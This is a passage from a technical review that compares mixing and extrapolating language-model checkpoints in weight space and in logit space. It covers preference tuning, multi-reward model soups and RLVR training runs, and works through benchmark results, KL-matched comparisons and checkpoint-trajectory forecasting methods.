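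Wortsman and colleagues checked the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, with λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. They first multiplied all the logits by a constant that calibrated the soup. When they excluded models trained at the highest learning rate, the prediction correlated strongly with the true difference and usually had the right sign. Without the calibration, the formula predicted the difference in error rate much less well.

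The first steps of the derivation do not require λ to be below 1. Above 1, the factor λ(1 − λ)/2 becomes negative, so both terms change sign. A convex loss then favours logit mixing, and V favours weight mixing. But the published formula is unreliable above 1, as the first two-weight case shows. With the first token as the correct label and λ = 0.5, the formula predicts that weight mixing's loss is 0.0033 higher than logit mixing's, which is correct to four decimal places. At λ = 2, it predicts a loss 0.0088 higher, but weight mixing's loss is actually 0.0122 lower.

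The formula gets the sign wrong because V uses h1 − h0 in place of the slope of the logit at λ. The two are equal at the midpoint of a quadratic curve, but the slope keeps changing beyond it. In the example, h1 − h0 is 0.56 and the slope at λ = 2 is 0.74. With the true slope, the prediction becomes 0.0115 lower, which is nearly right. The corrected formula can be used for short extrapolations if the gap is small and the curvature is roughly constant. It still needs a correct label for each input, which open-ended chat responses don't have.

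### Direct measurements of the logits

Kiss and colleagues compared the outputs of weight mixing and logit mixing on 50 pairs of their rearranged image classifiers. For each test image, they measured how each method moved the logits away from the first network's, and calculated the angle between the two movements. Logit mixing always moves the logits straight towards the second network's. Weight mixing initially moved them in a very different direction, and the angle shrank to zero only at the second network, where the two methods have to agree.

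Near the first network, the two methods produce almost the same logits despite the large angles between their movements, because both movements shrink to zero as λ approaches 0. The large angles therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the logits differ substantially there. The angles show that the curve starts in a different direction from the straight line between the endpoints. Some of that difference may not affect predictions, because the weight-mixed logits near the first network were close to a constant multiple of the original ones. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the model's confidence but not its preferred class.

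Their other measurements are better evidence that the policies differ. Weight mixing brought the class probabilities only slightly closer to those of an equal logit mixture, while logit mixing approached them much more quickly. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the coefficients chosen on separate validation images:

| Method | After 60 epochs | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 89.97 | 94.95 |
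| Second network | 90.01 | 94.97 |
| Weight mixing | 91.27 | 95.16 |
| Logit mixing | 92.37 | 95.79 |
| Both combined | 92.61 | 95.85 |

The combined method first mixes the weights, then mixes the resulting model's logits with those of the second network. Kiss and colleagues conclude that weight mixing contributes something that logit mixing lacks. However, the combined method's advantage in fully trained networks is only 0.06 points, and it requires tuning two coefficients instead of the one needed for logit mixing.

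Results on individual images are clearer evidence that weight mixing does not work by blending the two networks' predictions. A weight-mixed model with λ = 0.1 kept the first network's top prediction on about 9,880 of 10,000 images. It corrected about 60 of the first network's mistakes. The second network was right on 41 of these images, but an unrelated third network was right on 39, so the second network's predictions seem to have had little to do with the corrections.

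These classifiers started from different random weights, so their outputs probably curve far more along the line between them than a language model's outputs do between an SFT checkpoint and its aligned successor. All the mixtures also had λ between 0 and 1. The experiment shows that the two methods can differ noticeably even in that range, but the size of the difference does not carry over to language models.

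For language models there is a small comparison in which the step was short. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, predict how fine-tuning on a person's writing would change a model's logits, without changing the weights. Their method works as follows:

1. At each position in the writing sample, compare the model's predicted probabilities with the token that the person actually used.
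2. Run the model several times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, on both the sample and the current prompt. Estimate from these runs how a change in the logits on the sample carries over to the prompt.
3. Use this estimate to convert the errors from the first step into a shift in the prompt's logits.

The second step uses an estimate in place of the tangent kernel, so the method assumes that the model is locally linear. The method differs from logit mixing, which needs a second trained model, but both raise the question of whether a shift in logit space can reproduce a step in weight space.

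Zhang and colleagues compared a single step of their method with a single step of SFT for one author and one prompt. The cosine between the two logit shifts was 0.875 (about 29 degrees) over the ten tokens that their method raised most, which held more than 95% of the next-token probability. Over the top 50 tokens, it was 0.601 (about 53 degrees).

The first number overstates the agreement. The tokens were chosen because one method raised them most, so the entries of its shift are largely positive. If SFT also raised most of them, the cosine will be high whether or not the relative amounts match. Two lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 typically have a cosine of about 0.75. Adding a constant to every logit would also change the cosine without changing the policy. The mismatch is weak evidence about curvature, since it could easily come from estimating the kernel with a few noisy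 runs. At most, the example shows that a logit-space approximation can favour some of the same tokens as a very small weight update. It gives no reason to expect the same after hundreds of updates and an extrapolation.

### Different policies need not be worse ones

The full version of Zhang and colleagues' method did as well as SFT or slightly better on average, despite the imperfect match. On three personalisation tasks with Qwen3-8B, its average word overlap with the person's own text was 0.335, against 0.321 for SFT. Human judges preferred its imitation of the person's style in 31 of 50 comparisons, which could be due to chance. An inaccurate approximation to a training step can therefore still produce useful text, because the step itself was not the best possible one.

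Only logit mixing can be interpreted as changing the KL strength, so the second-order gap measures how far weight mixing departs from a policy with a known meaning. Developers have a reason to prefer logit mixing if they want to know what training at KL strength β/2 would have produced. But a model retrained at β/2 would not match the logit mixture exactly either, and the formula for the gap does not determine which method comes closer to the retrained model or which one users would prefer.

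Mixing weights may also generalise differently from mixing logits, as the experiments on model soups suggest. Averaging the logits of the fine-tuned CLIP models beat the uniform soup by 1.22 points on ImageNet but was 0.68 points worse on the shifted test sets. With the ViT-G models, a greedy logit ensemble nearly tied with the greedy soup on ImageNet, and the soup again did better on the shifted sets (85.02% against 84.33%). Averaging logits also improved calibration, while averaging weights did not. These experiments all average models, and the differences are small enough that the choice would often depend on compute.

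In one experiment that went beyond the segment between the checkpoints, the straight line in logit space did better. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to make CLIP forget a task by subtracting the weight change from fine-tuning on it, which corresponds to a negative λ. (At λ = −1 the factor in the gap is 1, the same as at λ = 2.) They tried this with the ordinary network and with the linearised one, whose logits change in a straight line along the slope at θ0. They chose the coefficient separately for each, requiring the model to keep about 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet. In the smallest network, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell from 48.4% to 24.0% with the ordinary network and to 14.8% with the linearised one. In the largest, it fell from 64.4% to 18.0% and 12.1%. The curvature of the logits made the weight-space step less effective at forgetting, even though the linearised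 models had been worse at the tasks after fine-tuning.

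## Comparisons on preference-tuned models

Because of the second-order gap, weight mixing and logit mixing give different policies from the same two checkpoints, and only tests can establish which policy is better. Comparing the two methods' scores at the same λ can be very misleading, because the same λ can put their policies at different distances from the SFT policy.

### What a fair comparison needs

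The two-weight network in which tuning lowers the logit from 1 to 0.84 is an example of how large the mismatch can be. At λ = 5, its logit is 0.2 under logit mixing and −1.0 under weight mixing. The KL divergences from the SFT policy are 0.075 and 0.462, so weight mixing has gone about six times as far. Weight mixing reaches a divergence of 0.075 at λ = 2.91, where it gives exactly the same policy as logit mixing at λ = 5. In this network, then, the methods differ only in how far they go for a given λ. (With one context and two tokens, a policy is a single number, so nothing else could differ. A real model can move the same distance in many directions.)

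Reward tends to rise as a model diverges from the SFT policy. Liu and colleagues summarise earlier findings that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and that human ratings of summaries first improve and then get worse as the divergence increases. Under the square-root rule, a method that reaches four times the KL divergence gains twice the reward, even if it is no better at any given divergence. Researchers should therefore plot reward against KL divergence over a range of λ for each method, and compare the curves at the same divergence.

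The divergence is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the mixed model and averaging the log-ratio of its probabilities to the SFT model's. Logit mixing already computes both sets of probabilities during generation, but weight mixing requires the SFT model to score the responses afterward.

A developer who only wants the best model can instead compare the methods, each at its best λ. The developer should choose λ on held-out prompts, try a similar number of values for each method, and use a different judge from the one that gives the final scores. Access to held-out data also gives a method an advantage over a baseline that doesn't use it. To check how much this mattered for ExPO, Zheng and colleagues trained their DPO models further on the 1,000 held-out examples. For the model trained on 20% of the data, the extra training raised the reward from 4.37 to 4.46, while extrapolation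 raised it from 4.37 to 6.08. For the fully trained model, the extra training lowered the reward from 5.66 to 5.64, while extrapolation raised it from 5.66 to 5.81. So the held-out data explains little of ExPO's gain.

Both kinds of comparison also need to control for response length. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a raw win rate will favour the method that lengthens answers more. KL divergence also accumulates over more tokens in a longer response. In the ExPO preprint, extrapolating the largest InternLM2 model raised its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 10.1 points, but its length-controlled win rate by only 2.4.

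### Logits against weights on Zephyr

The closest thing to a direct test on a preference-tuned model is in an appendix to the DeRa paper. Liu and colleagues mixed the two Zephyr-7b checkpoints at values of λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, once through the logits and once through the weights. GPT-4 then graded the answers to MT-Bench's 160 questions. The two methods must agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so they can differ only at the four values between 0 and 1 and the five above 1.

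Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing weights is feasible and takes less compute than mixing logits, but performs worse. They compared the methods at equal λ without matching the KL divergence or controlling for length, so part of the gap could come from the methods having moved the model different distances. The gap could also be due to chance. If the grades of single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 160 has a standard error of about 0.16.

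The experiment also gives little information about extrapolation, because the MT-Bench score was already near its peak at λ = 1. Liu and colleagues expected little improvement from changing the KL strength in either direction.

Retraining Zephyr at twice the KL strength barely changed its MT-Bench score (7.23 against 7.37), so this benchmark is not sensitive enough to compare two ways of changing λ well. The retrained model scored 54.72 on TruthfulQA, keeping about 80% of the gain from preference tuning, and averaged 61.55 against 59.23 over the six public benchmarks. Liu and colleagues did not report scores on those six benchmarks for weight mixing or logit mixing, which would have helped show which method came closer to the retrained model.

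### Why ExPO reports gains on Zephyr

The lack of improvement above λ = 1 does not really conflict with ExPO's results on the same model and benchmark, although ExPO improved every Zephyr model that Zheng and colleagues tried. According to the ExPO preprint, extrapolating Zephyr-7b-beta, the model that Liu and colleagues used, raised its MT-Bench score from 7.02 to 7.06. Liu and colleagues measured 7.37 for the same model without any mixing. The two groups' baseline scores differ by 0.35, almost nine times the gain from extrapolation.

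ExPO's larger gains on Zephyr models were on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zephyr-7b-alpha, an earlier release, gained 3.6 points in length-controlled win rate on that benchmark but only 0.02 points on MT-Bench. Zephyr-7b-beta gained 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The fully trained model in the controlled experiments, which gained about 3 points, is another Zephyr model. Its developers started from a different SFT checkpoint than Zephyr-7b-beta's and used β = 0.01 instead of 0.1. If ExPO worked mainly by undoing the KL penalty, the model with the weaker penalty should gain less. It gained more, which is mild evidence that unfinished training also matters, though the two models differ in more than β.

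Whether extrapolation seems to work can depend on the benchmark. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues applied logit mixing to one pair of models at several values of λ and evaluated it on three chat benchmarks. They made the aligned model by adding one layer at the bottom of the SFT model and tuning only that layer. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The first two columns of scores are win rates in per cent.

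| λ | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.06 | 6.99 | 6.43 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 12.19 | 7.26 | 7.03 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 20.45 | 7.46 | 7.13 |
| 1.5 | 29.8 | 21.99 | 7.67 | 7.31 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 20.90 | 7.36 | 7.04 |

Increasing λ from 1 to 2 raised the Arena-Hard win rate by almost ten points, left the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate about the same, and slightly lowered both MT-Bench scores. The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 17.86% to 21.09%. Longer answers may therefore account for some of the gain in the Arena-Hard win rate, which is not corrected for length here.

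With Qwen2.5 7B, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the first-turn MT-Bench score from 8.21 to 8.51 but lowered the second-turn score from 6.70 to 5.58. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Zephyr's developers used the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Half of the MT-Bench score comes from follow-up questions, so a gain on single instructions may appear on AlpacaEval but not on MT-Bench. This would explain much of the apparent disagreement between DeRa and ExPO without assuming any difference between extrapolating in logit space and in weight space.

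Differences in the choice of λ probably matter less. For Zephyr-7b-beta, Zheng and colleagues' search selected α = 0.1, or λ = 1.1, which is between two of the values that Liu and colleagues tried. Liu and colleagues could have missed a narrow peak there, but Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench score at that point is barely above the original model's. Sampling probably doesn't explain the MT-Bench results either, because Zheng and colleagues used the benchmark's own settings. On AlpacaEval, Zheng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and penalised repetition, which may have hidden some loss of fluency from extrapolation.

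The results on GSM8K are harder to explain. According to the preprint, extrapolating Zephyr-7b-beta's weights to λ = 1.1 raised its GSM8K score from 11.4 to 27.3, and Zephyr-7b-alpha's score doubled from 14.0 to 28.3. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar improvement for Zephyr-7b-beta by retraining with a stronger penalty, which should move the model in the opposite direction. Zephyr's low score at λ = 1 probably reflects, in part, the way it writes its answers, and a small change in either direction lets the scoring program find them. If the scores measured arithmetic ability, Zephyr-7b-beta would have lost 24 points between λ = 0 and λ = 1 and regained 16 by λ = 1.1, which is less likely. For the other ten models, extrapolation changed the score by between −7.7 and +3.4 points.

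### Models tuned for several rewards

Researchers have also compared weight mixing and logit mixing as ways to combine models tuned for different rewards. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) starts from one SFT model, tunes a separate copy for each reward, and averages the copies' weights using nonnegative coefficients that sum to one. A user who cares more about one reward can give its model a larger coefficient without further training.

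One experiment used two copies of LLaMA-7b tuned to summarise news, one with a reward for completeness and the other with a reward for factual accuracy. It compared averages of the two models with models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. Each method's score was the area between its trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, averaging scored 0.367 and training on the summed rewards scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging two trained models therefore did about as well as training a separate model for each weighting of the rewards.

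For logit mixing there is again a derivation. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is λ1 r1 + λ2 r2 + …, the best policy is proportional to

π0(y)^(1−Λ) · π1(y)^λ1 · π2(y)^λ2 · …

where π1, π2 and so on are the ideal policies for the separate rewards, all with the same β, and Λ is the sum of the coefficients. If the coefficients sum to one, the exponent of the SFT policy is zero, so one can mix the tuned models without running the SFT model at all.

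Rame and colleagues compared mixing weights with mixing predictions on image captioning. They tuned one network for BLEU1, which rewards using words that appear in human-written captions, and another for ROUGE, which rewards covering the words of those captions. Mixing the two networks' predictions gave better scores than mixing their weights. They say the comparison is unfair because running both networks doubles the compute needed for inference. That is a good reason to choose weight mixing, but it doesn't reduce the difference in quality. Liu and colleagues cite this result as consistent with theirs on Zephyr, although a captioning network tuned on word overlap is very different from a chat model.

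*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) extends the comparison to language models. Its method, multi-objective decoding, combines the predictions of several tuned models at each token. The paper compares it with rewarded soups and with retraining on the weighted reward, on tasks that include Reddit summaries, a helpful assistant and safety. The experiments compare the methods' trade-offs between rewards, but not their KL divergence from the SFT policy. According to the paper, the divergence cannot be measured directly because the method "does not yield a sampling policy", so it offers example responses as a sign that the outputs stay close.

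That explanation seems too strict, because a program that samples from mixed logits can use the log-ratios of its responses to estimate the divergence. Without that estimate, a method's higher rewards could come just from moving further from the SFT policy.

### Averaging tuned models and extrapolating past one

These results apply only partly to extrapolation. Rame and colleagues assume that, for each reward, the averaged model scores at least as well as the corresponding average of the separate models' scores. This assumption doesn't cover weights beyond a tuned model. They also assume in their theoretical analysis that the tuned models stay close together.

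The average of two tuned models also tends to lie closer to the SFT checkpoint than the models themselves do. If the two tuning updates are equally long and at right angles, the average is 0.71 times as far from the checkpoint as either model. Extrapolating one model to λ = 2 doubles its distance from the checkpoint. A comparison of logit mixing and weight mixing near the SFT checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how they compare at twice the length of the tuning step.

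The SFT policy also cancels out when the coefficients sum to one, but not in extrapolation, where errors in its probabilities affect every response.

Tao and colleagues use a simple model of logit errors that helps to explain when this does harm. Let e0 and e1 be the differences between the two checkpoints' logits and those of an ideal model. The error of the mixed logits is then

λe1 − (λ − 1)e0

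If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the mixture's error at λ = 2 has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Averaging two tuned models with errors of the same kind gives a standard deviation of about 0.71.

Now suppose instead that the earlier checkpoint makes the same errors as the later one, only k times as large. The mixture's error becomes

(1 − (λ − 1)(k − 1)) · e1

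With k = 1.5 and λ = 2, extrapolation halves the error. So how well extrapolation works depends heavily on whether the two checkpoints make the same mistakes. Averaging is safer because its typical error can't exceed that of the worse model, whatever the correlation.

### A head-to-head test of extrapolation

Tao and colleagues also compared weight extrapolation with logit extrapolation, using checkpoints from the first and second epochs of supervised fine-tuning. Although this was not preference tuning, the test meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. Both methods used the same two checkpoints. The researchers chose the coefficients on held-out data and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. The scores are accuracies on legal, mathematical and logical questions, so no judge could favour long answers. The table gives the average accuracy over the three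 tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Second-epoch checkpoint | Weight extrapolation | Logit extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.76 | 50.48 | 50.21 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.17 | 53.12 | 52.62 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.27 | 64.95 | 65.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.68 | 55.77 | 57.71 |

Weight extrapolation and logit extrapolation each did better on two of the four models, and on six of the twelve combinations of model and task. Weight extrapolation was slightly more reliable, improving on the second-epoch checkpoint in 102 of 120 runs, against 95 for logit extrapolation. The only large difference was with Llama, where logit extrapolation did better, mostly because of maths (53.13% against 49.74%). All the tasks were in Chinese, and Llama had seen less Chinese than the other models. Tao and colleagues think this left Llama especially undertrained, but that alone does not explain why logit extrapolation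 helped it more than weight extrapolation did.

The two methods also helped on similar questions. Tao and colleagues divided the legal questions into three equal groups by the length of the fine-tuned model's answer. For DeepSeek, weight extrapolation added 1.67 points in the group with the longest answers and 0.05 in the group with the shortest. Logit extrapolation added 1.60 points in the longest-answer group and lost 0.18 in the shortest-answer group.

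Logit extrapolation used a filter that allowed only tokens the second-epoch checkpoint scored highly. Without such a filter, a wrong token can become likely just because the earlier checkpoint gave it an extremely low logit. Plain logit mixing, as in DeRa, has no filter and might have done worse in this test.

Checkpoints from two epochs of training on the same data probably make similar errors, which favours logit extrapolation. An SFT checkpoint and its aligned successor are separated by a whole stage of training on different data. Tao and colleagues tried something similar when they mixed the logits of their weight-extrapolated model with those of the chat model they had started from, giving the chat model a negative coefficient. The result was often worse than the ordinary fine-tuned model, especially in maths. But Zhu and colleagues got their gains on Arena-Hard by extrapolating from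 an SFT model through a preference-tuned one, so logit extrapolation can work across a full training stage. Preference tuning may change a model too little to alter most of its errors.

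## Comparisons on reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

Tao and colleagues extrapolated from two points of one training run. Other researchers have done this on a larger scale with reasoning models trained by RLVR, where a run lasts hundreds or thousands of steps and leaves many checkpoints. One broad study is *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), previously titled *Not All Steps are Informative*. Its main claim is that a model's weights and outputs both change linearly with the number of training steps.

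### Training time in place of penalty strength

Suppose the two checkpoints come from steps t0 and t1 of the same run. If the weights and logits both change at a constant rate, either kind of mixing gives the model at step T when

λ = (T − t0) / (t1 − t0)

With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, for example, λ = 3 corresponds to step 900. Extrapolation therefore predicts a later checkpoint, and a developer can check the prediction by continuing the run. Comparing weight mixing and logit mixing at equal λ also makes more sense here than in preference tuning, because both methods approximate the same step.

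These runs used little or no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues trained without one, but they also took some checkpoints from other projects, which may have used different settings. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*.

With no penalty, β and β/λ are both zero, so logit extrapolation has no weaker penalty to approximate. A coefficient of 0.001 is little different. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy at strength β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.001 that factor has more than 400 digits, so the ideal model would solve every problem that the starting model had any realistic chance of solving. GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, also rescales the rewards, which makes the factor even larger. Real runs end far from this optimum; the smallest model that Wei and colleagues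 trained solved 71.5% of its test problems.

There is another way to give λ a meaning. Imagine that each training step multiplied the probability of every response y by exp(η r(y)), for some small η, and then rescaled. After t steps the policy would be proportional to

π0(y) exp(ηt · r(y))

which is the best policy at KL strength 1/(ηt). Stopping early would then act like a penalty, and a geometric mixture of whole responses at λ = 2 would give exactly the policy after twice as many steps. Real training changes shared weights and cannot adjust each response separately, so whether it behaves like this has to be measured.

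### How straight the runs are

Wang and colleagues report results for twelve RLVR runs on Qwen, Llama and Nemotron models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The runs used three reinforcement learning algorithms. Eleven trained on maths or similar reasoning problems, and one trained on instruction-following tasks that a program can check.

To measure linearity in weight space, they fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step and calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. They left out weights that never changed. To measure it in the outputs, they had the starting model write 64 solutions to each AIME24 problem, kept these texts fixed, and recorded the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token.

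The median R² of the linear fits was between 0.732 and 0.868 for weights and between 0.732 and 0.835 for token log-probabilities. The log-probabilities that changed most also tended to change most linearly. Many of these belonged to connecting words such as "wait" and "but", while the log-probabilities of tokens in the calculations barely changed.

An SFT run had much lower medians, 0.426 for weights and 0.344 for tokens. But it also used a different starting model and a learning rate a thousand times higher than in most of the RLVR runs, so the contrast does not show that reinforcement learning causes the linearity.

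The first version of the paper attributed much of the effect to Adam, the standard optimiser, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient. That explanation now looks incomplete, because a run with plain gradient descent was almost as linear (a median of 0.810 for weights, against 0.845 with Adam). The current version argues from the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, and ignoring some details of GRPO, the gradient is

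√(p/(1 − p)) · v

where p is the share of responses that are correct and v is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses. If training moves the weights so little that v hardly changes, every step points the same way. This is the kernel-regime assumption again. The formula supports a straight path better than it supports a constant speed, since the factor in front of v grows by a quarter as p rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

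R² can be fairly high even without a linear trend. The curve t² between 0 and 1 has an R² of 0.94 against a straight line, yet the line through its endpoints predicts 3 at t = 3, where the curve reaches 9. Even a random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44 against time. Medians near 0.8 therefore show that RLVR moves weights and outputs steadily in one direction, but there could still be enough curvature to make weight mixing and logit mixing differ at large λ. Wang and colleagues also measured nonlinearity more directly over the range that training covered. In a typical layer, they found that the quadratic part of the change in the output, which comes from the weights and the layer's input changing together, was very small next to the linear part.

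A harder test is to fit the line to early checkpoints and predict later ones. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) fitted the first ten checkpoints of four models and predicted the main component of each weight matrix's change at the next five. More than half of the predictions had an R² below zero, meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average of the true values.

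Their test is much stricter than the earlier one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If a weight moves by 1 per checkpoint and the forecast is always 12% too low, the forecast at checkpoint 13 would be 11.4 instead of 13, which is good enough for many purposes. But the R² over checkpoints 11 to 15 would be −0.23, because the true values vary so little over that period. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear forecasts are inadequate and train a small non-linear predictor instead. They report that this reduces the compute used for RLVR by about 37.5% with no loss of performance.

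### Forecasting a later checkpoint and beating the run

For extrapolation, Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on maths problems. When they extrapolated its weights from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME24 rose to nearly 0.36 at the equivalent of step 900 and then fell. Ordinary training reached 0.349 after 800 steps and 0.383 after 1,200, so the forecast for step 900 was about right. Because ordinary training kept improving beyond that point, its weights must have departed from the extrapolated line in ways that affected accuracy. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two later choices of t1.

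Extrapolation in logit space outperformed standard reinforcement learning by up to 3% on maths and programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it continues the stable direction of earlier training and avoids the deterioration that often occurs late in a run.

These two experiments do not establish which space is better. The paper does not give the checkpoints or the λ behind the logit result, and the experiments measure different things. The weight-space experiment tested how far an early checkpoint could predict later ones, while the logit-space experiment tested whether extrapolation could beat standard training. A small extra step from a late checkpoint might easily beat standard training but be useless for predicting later checkpoints from an early one.

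Another experiment alternated between training and weight extrapolation so that real gradients could correct the direction. With 20 training steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 0.38 on AIME24 after 180 real steps, while standard training needed 1,100 steps to reach that level. At equal numbers of real training steps, alternating scored higher than standard training on AIME24 at all four budgets tested, including 0.398 against 0.349 at 800 steps. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored lower at two of the four.

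Raising the learning rate does not have the same effect as extrapolation. A tenfold increase lowered AIME24 accuracy from 0.42 to 0.32. According to Wang and colleagues, the gradient of a single step has a correlation below 0.03 with the run's dominant direction. Almost all of each step is noise, and the dominant direction appears only when many steps add up.

### Reducing the run to its main direction

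If most of each step is noise, it might help to separate out the trend before extrapolating. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this one checkpoint at a time in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They used singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the change in each weight matrix during training into components, each the product of one column and one row. Keeping only the largest component, scaled up to the norm of the full change, recovered about 99% of the gain in reasoning scores on average. The method did not work for models trained by SFT or by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

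Their forecasting method, AlphaRL, fits a linear relation between these components and the checkpoints' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, then solves for the component that corresponds to the target accuracy. The fits have an average R² of 0.914, but this is weak evidence of linearity. Each component consists of thousands of numbers, far more than there are checkpoints, so the fitting method could match almost any set of accuracies, even if random vectors replaced the components.

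The benchmark scores are better evidence. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the table gives average accuracies in per cent on six benchmarks, for three training algorithms.

| Algorithm | 40% of training | 40% with AlphaRL | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 |

AlphaRL recovered nearly all of the remaining gain with DAPO and about half of it with RLOO. The fit used accuracies on MATH-500, which was also one of the six benchmarks, so AlphaRL had a slight advantage. Starting from 10% of training, AlphaRL reached averages of only 43.4 to 46.5.

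Wei and colleagues use all the early checkpoints together. Their method, RELEX, treats each weight tensor (a matrix or vector of weights) separately:

1. Subtract the starting weights from those at each step up to a cutoff, and write each difference as one long vector.
2. Use SVD to find the single direction v that accounts for most of these differences.
3. Project every difference onto v, which gives one number c per step.
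4. Fit a straight line c = at + b, extend it to the target step T, and add (aT + b)v to the starting weights.

AlphaRL and RELEX are both called "rank-1", but they approximate different things. AlphaRL approximates the change in a matrix at one checkpoint. RELEX approximates the path the matrix takes through training, so the change at any given step can have any rank. For most tensors, RELEX's coefficient c followed a straight line over training, with an R² above 0.98.

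They trained three models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a larger collection of competition problems. They then compared the extrapolation methods using the first 15% of training for the two smaller models and the first 20% for the largest. The table gives MATH accuracy in per cent, with the average over MATH and five other maths benchmarks in brackets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
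|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2 (19.1) | 64.0 (26.2) | 73.9 (30.8) |
| Full RLVR | 71.5 (28.4) | 85.5 (42.3) | 88.5 (47.1) |
| ExPO | 67.7 (27.2) | 82.7 (39.8) | 85.5 (41.7) |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 (26.3) | 80.7 (36.6) | 85.0 (41.5) |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 (25.0) | 79.2 (36.7) | 81.8 (40.7) |
| Weight extrapolation | 70.4 (28.3) | 82.8 (40.3) | 87.2 (43.7) |
| RELEX | 71.6 (30.0) | 85.6 (43.0) | 87.4 (46.2) |

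Weight extrapolation beat logit extrapolation on all three models, by 3.6 to 5.5 points on MATH. Both used two checkpoints and the same formula for λ, so this compares the two spaces more fairly than Wang and colleagues did. Logit extrapolation scored below RELEX's forecasts for step 100 (67.8, 79.6 and 83.7), so it may have improved little or not at all on the checkpoint it started from.

The steps in this comparison were very long. If the earlier checkpoint was the starting model and the target was step 500, λ was 6.7 for the smaller models and 5 for the largest. At λ = 6.7, the second-order gap is about 19 times the curvature, so the two methods can give very different policies even if the network is only slightly curved. The result suggests that logit mixing works less well than weight extrapolation when λ is very large. It does not contradict the gain that Wang and colleagues found from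 logit extrapolation, which could have come from a much shorter step.

ExPO and two-endpoint weight extrapolation have almost the same formula. When both start from step 0, they search the same line and differ only in the choice of λ. Wei and colleagues used a fixed coefficient for ExPO. Its MATH scores were lower by 2.7, 0.1 and 1.7 points, perhaps only because that coefficient was not the best one.

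RELEX's lead over plain weight extrapolation is also less certain than it appears in the table. On MATH, the lead was 1.2, 2.8 and 0.2 points for the three models. The two smaller models used a cutoff of step 75, which turned out to be the best of the four cutoffs tested for predicting step 500. With the other three cutoffs, RELEX scored between 70.4 and 70.9 on the smallest model and between 83.7 and 85.0 on the middle one. The gains on other benchmarks come partly from small competitions such as AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so solving a few more problems can raise the score by several points.

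### What fitting many checkpoints removes

Extrapolating from two checkpoints multiplies their noise. Suppose that a coefficient grows linearly with the number of steps, and that each saved value has an independent error with standard deviation σ. Extrapolating from an exact starting value through step 75 to step 500 multiplies the error at step 75 by 500/75, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 6.7σ. Fitting a least-squares line to all 75 values reduces this to about 2.5σ.

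The benefit depends on the errors being independent. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so some of the noise accumulates. If all of it accumulated, as in a random walk, the least-squares slope would have about 20% more variance than the slope from the two endpoints, and the values in between would add no information about the trend.

RELEX also removes noise by keeping only one direction per tensor. This direction, v, is an average of all the observed changes, weighted towards the larger, later ones. Temporary movements mostly cancel in this average, and projecting onto v discards the remaining movement at right angles to it. In one tensor that Wei and colleagues examined, the first direction accounted for 81.4% of the variation among the top five. Movement along it was smooth, while movement along the other four fluctuated.

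On the smallest model at step 500, extrapolation from two checkpoints scored 70.4% on MATH, a line fitted to the raw weights over many checkpoints scored 70.7%, and RELEX scored 71.6%. Most of RELEX's small gain over two-checkpoint extrapolation therefore seems to come from the projection. Keeping five directions gave 70.6%, and keeping ten gave 70.5%. A neural network that predicted the coefficients scored 72.1%, slightly more than RELEX's straight line. It did worse at some earlier steps, so the claim that non-linear forecasting brings no further gain holds only on balance.

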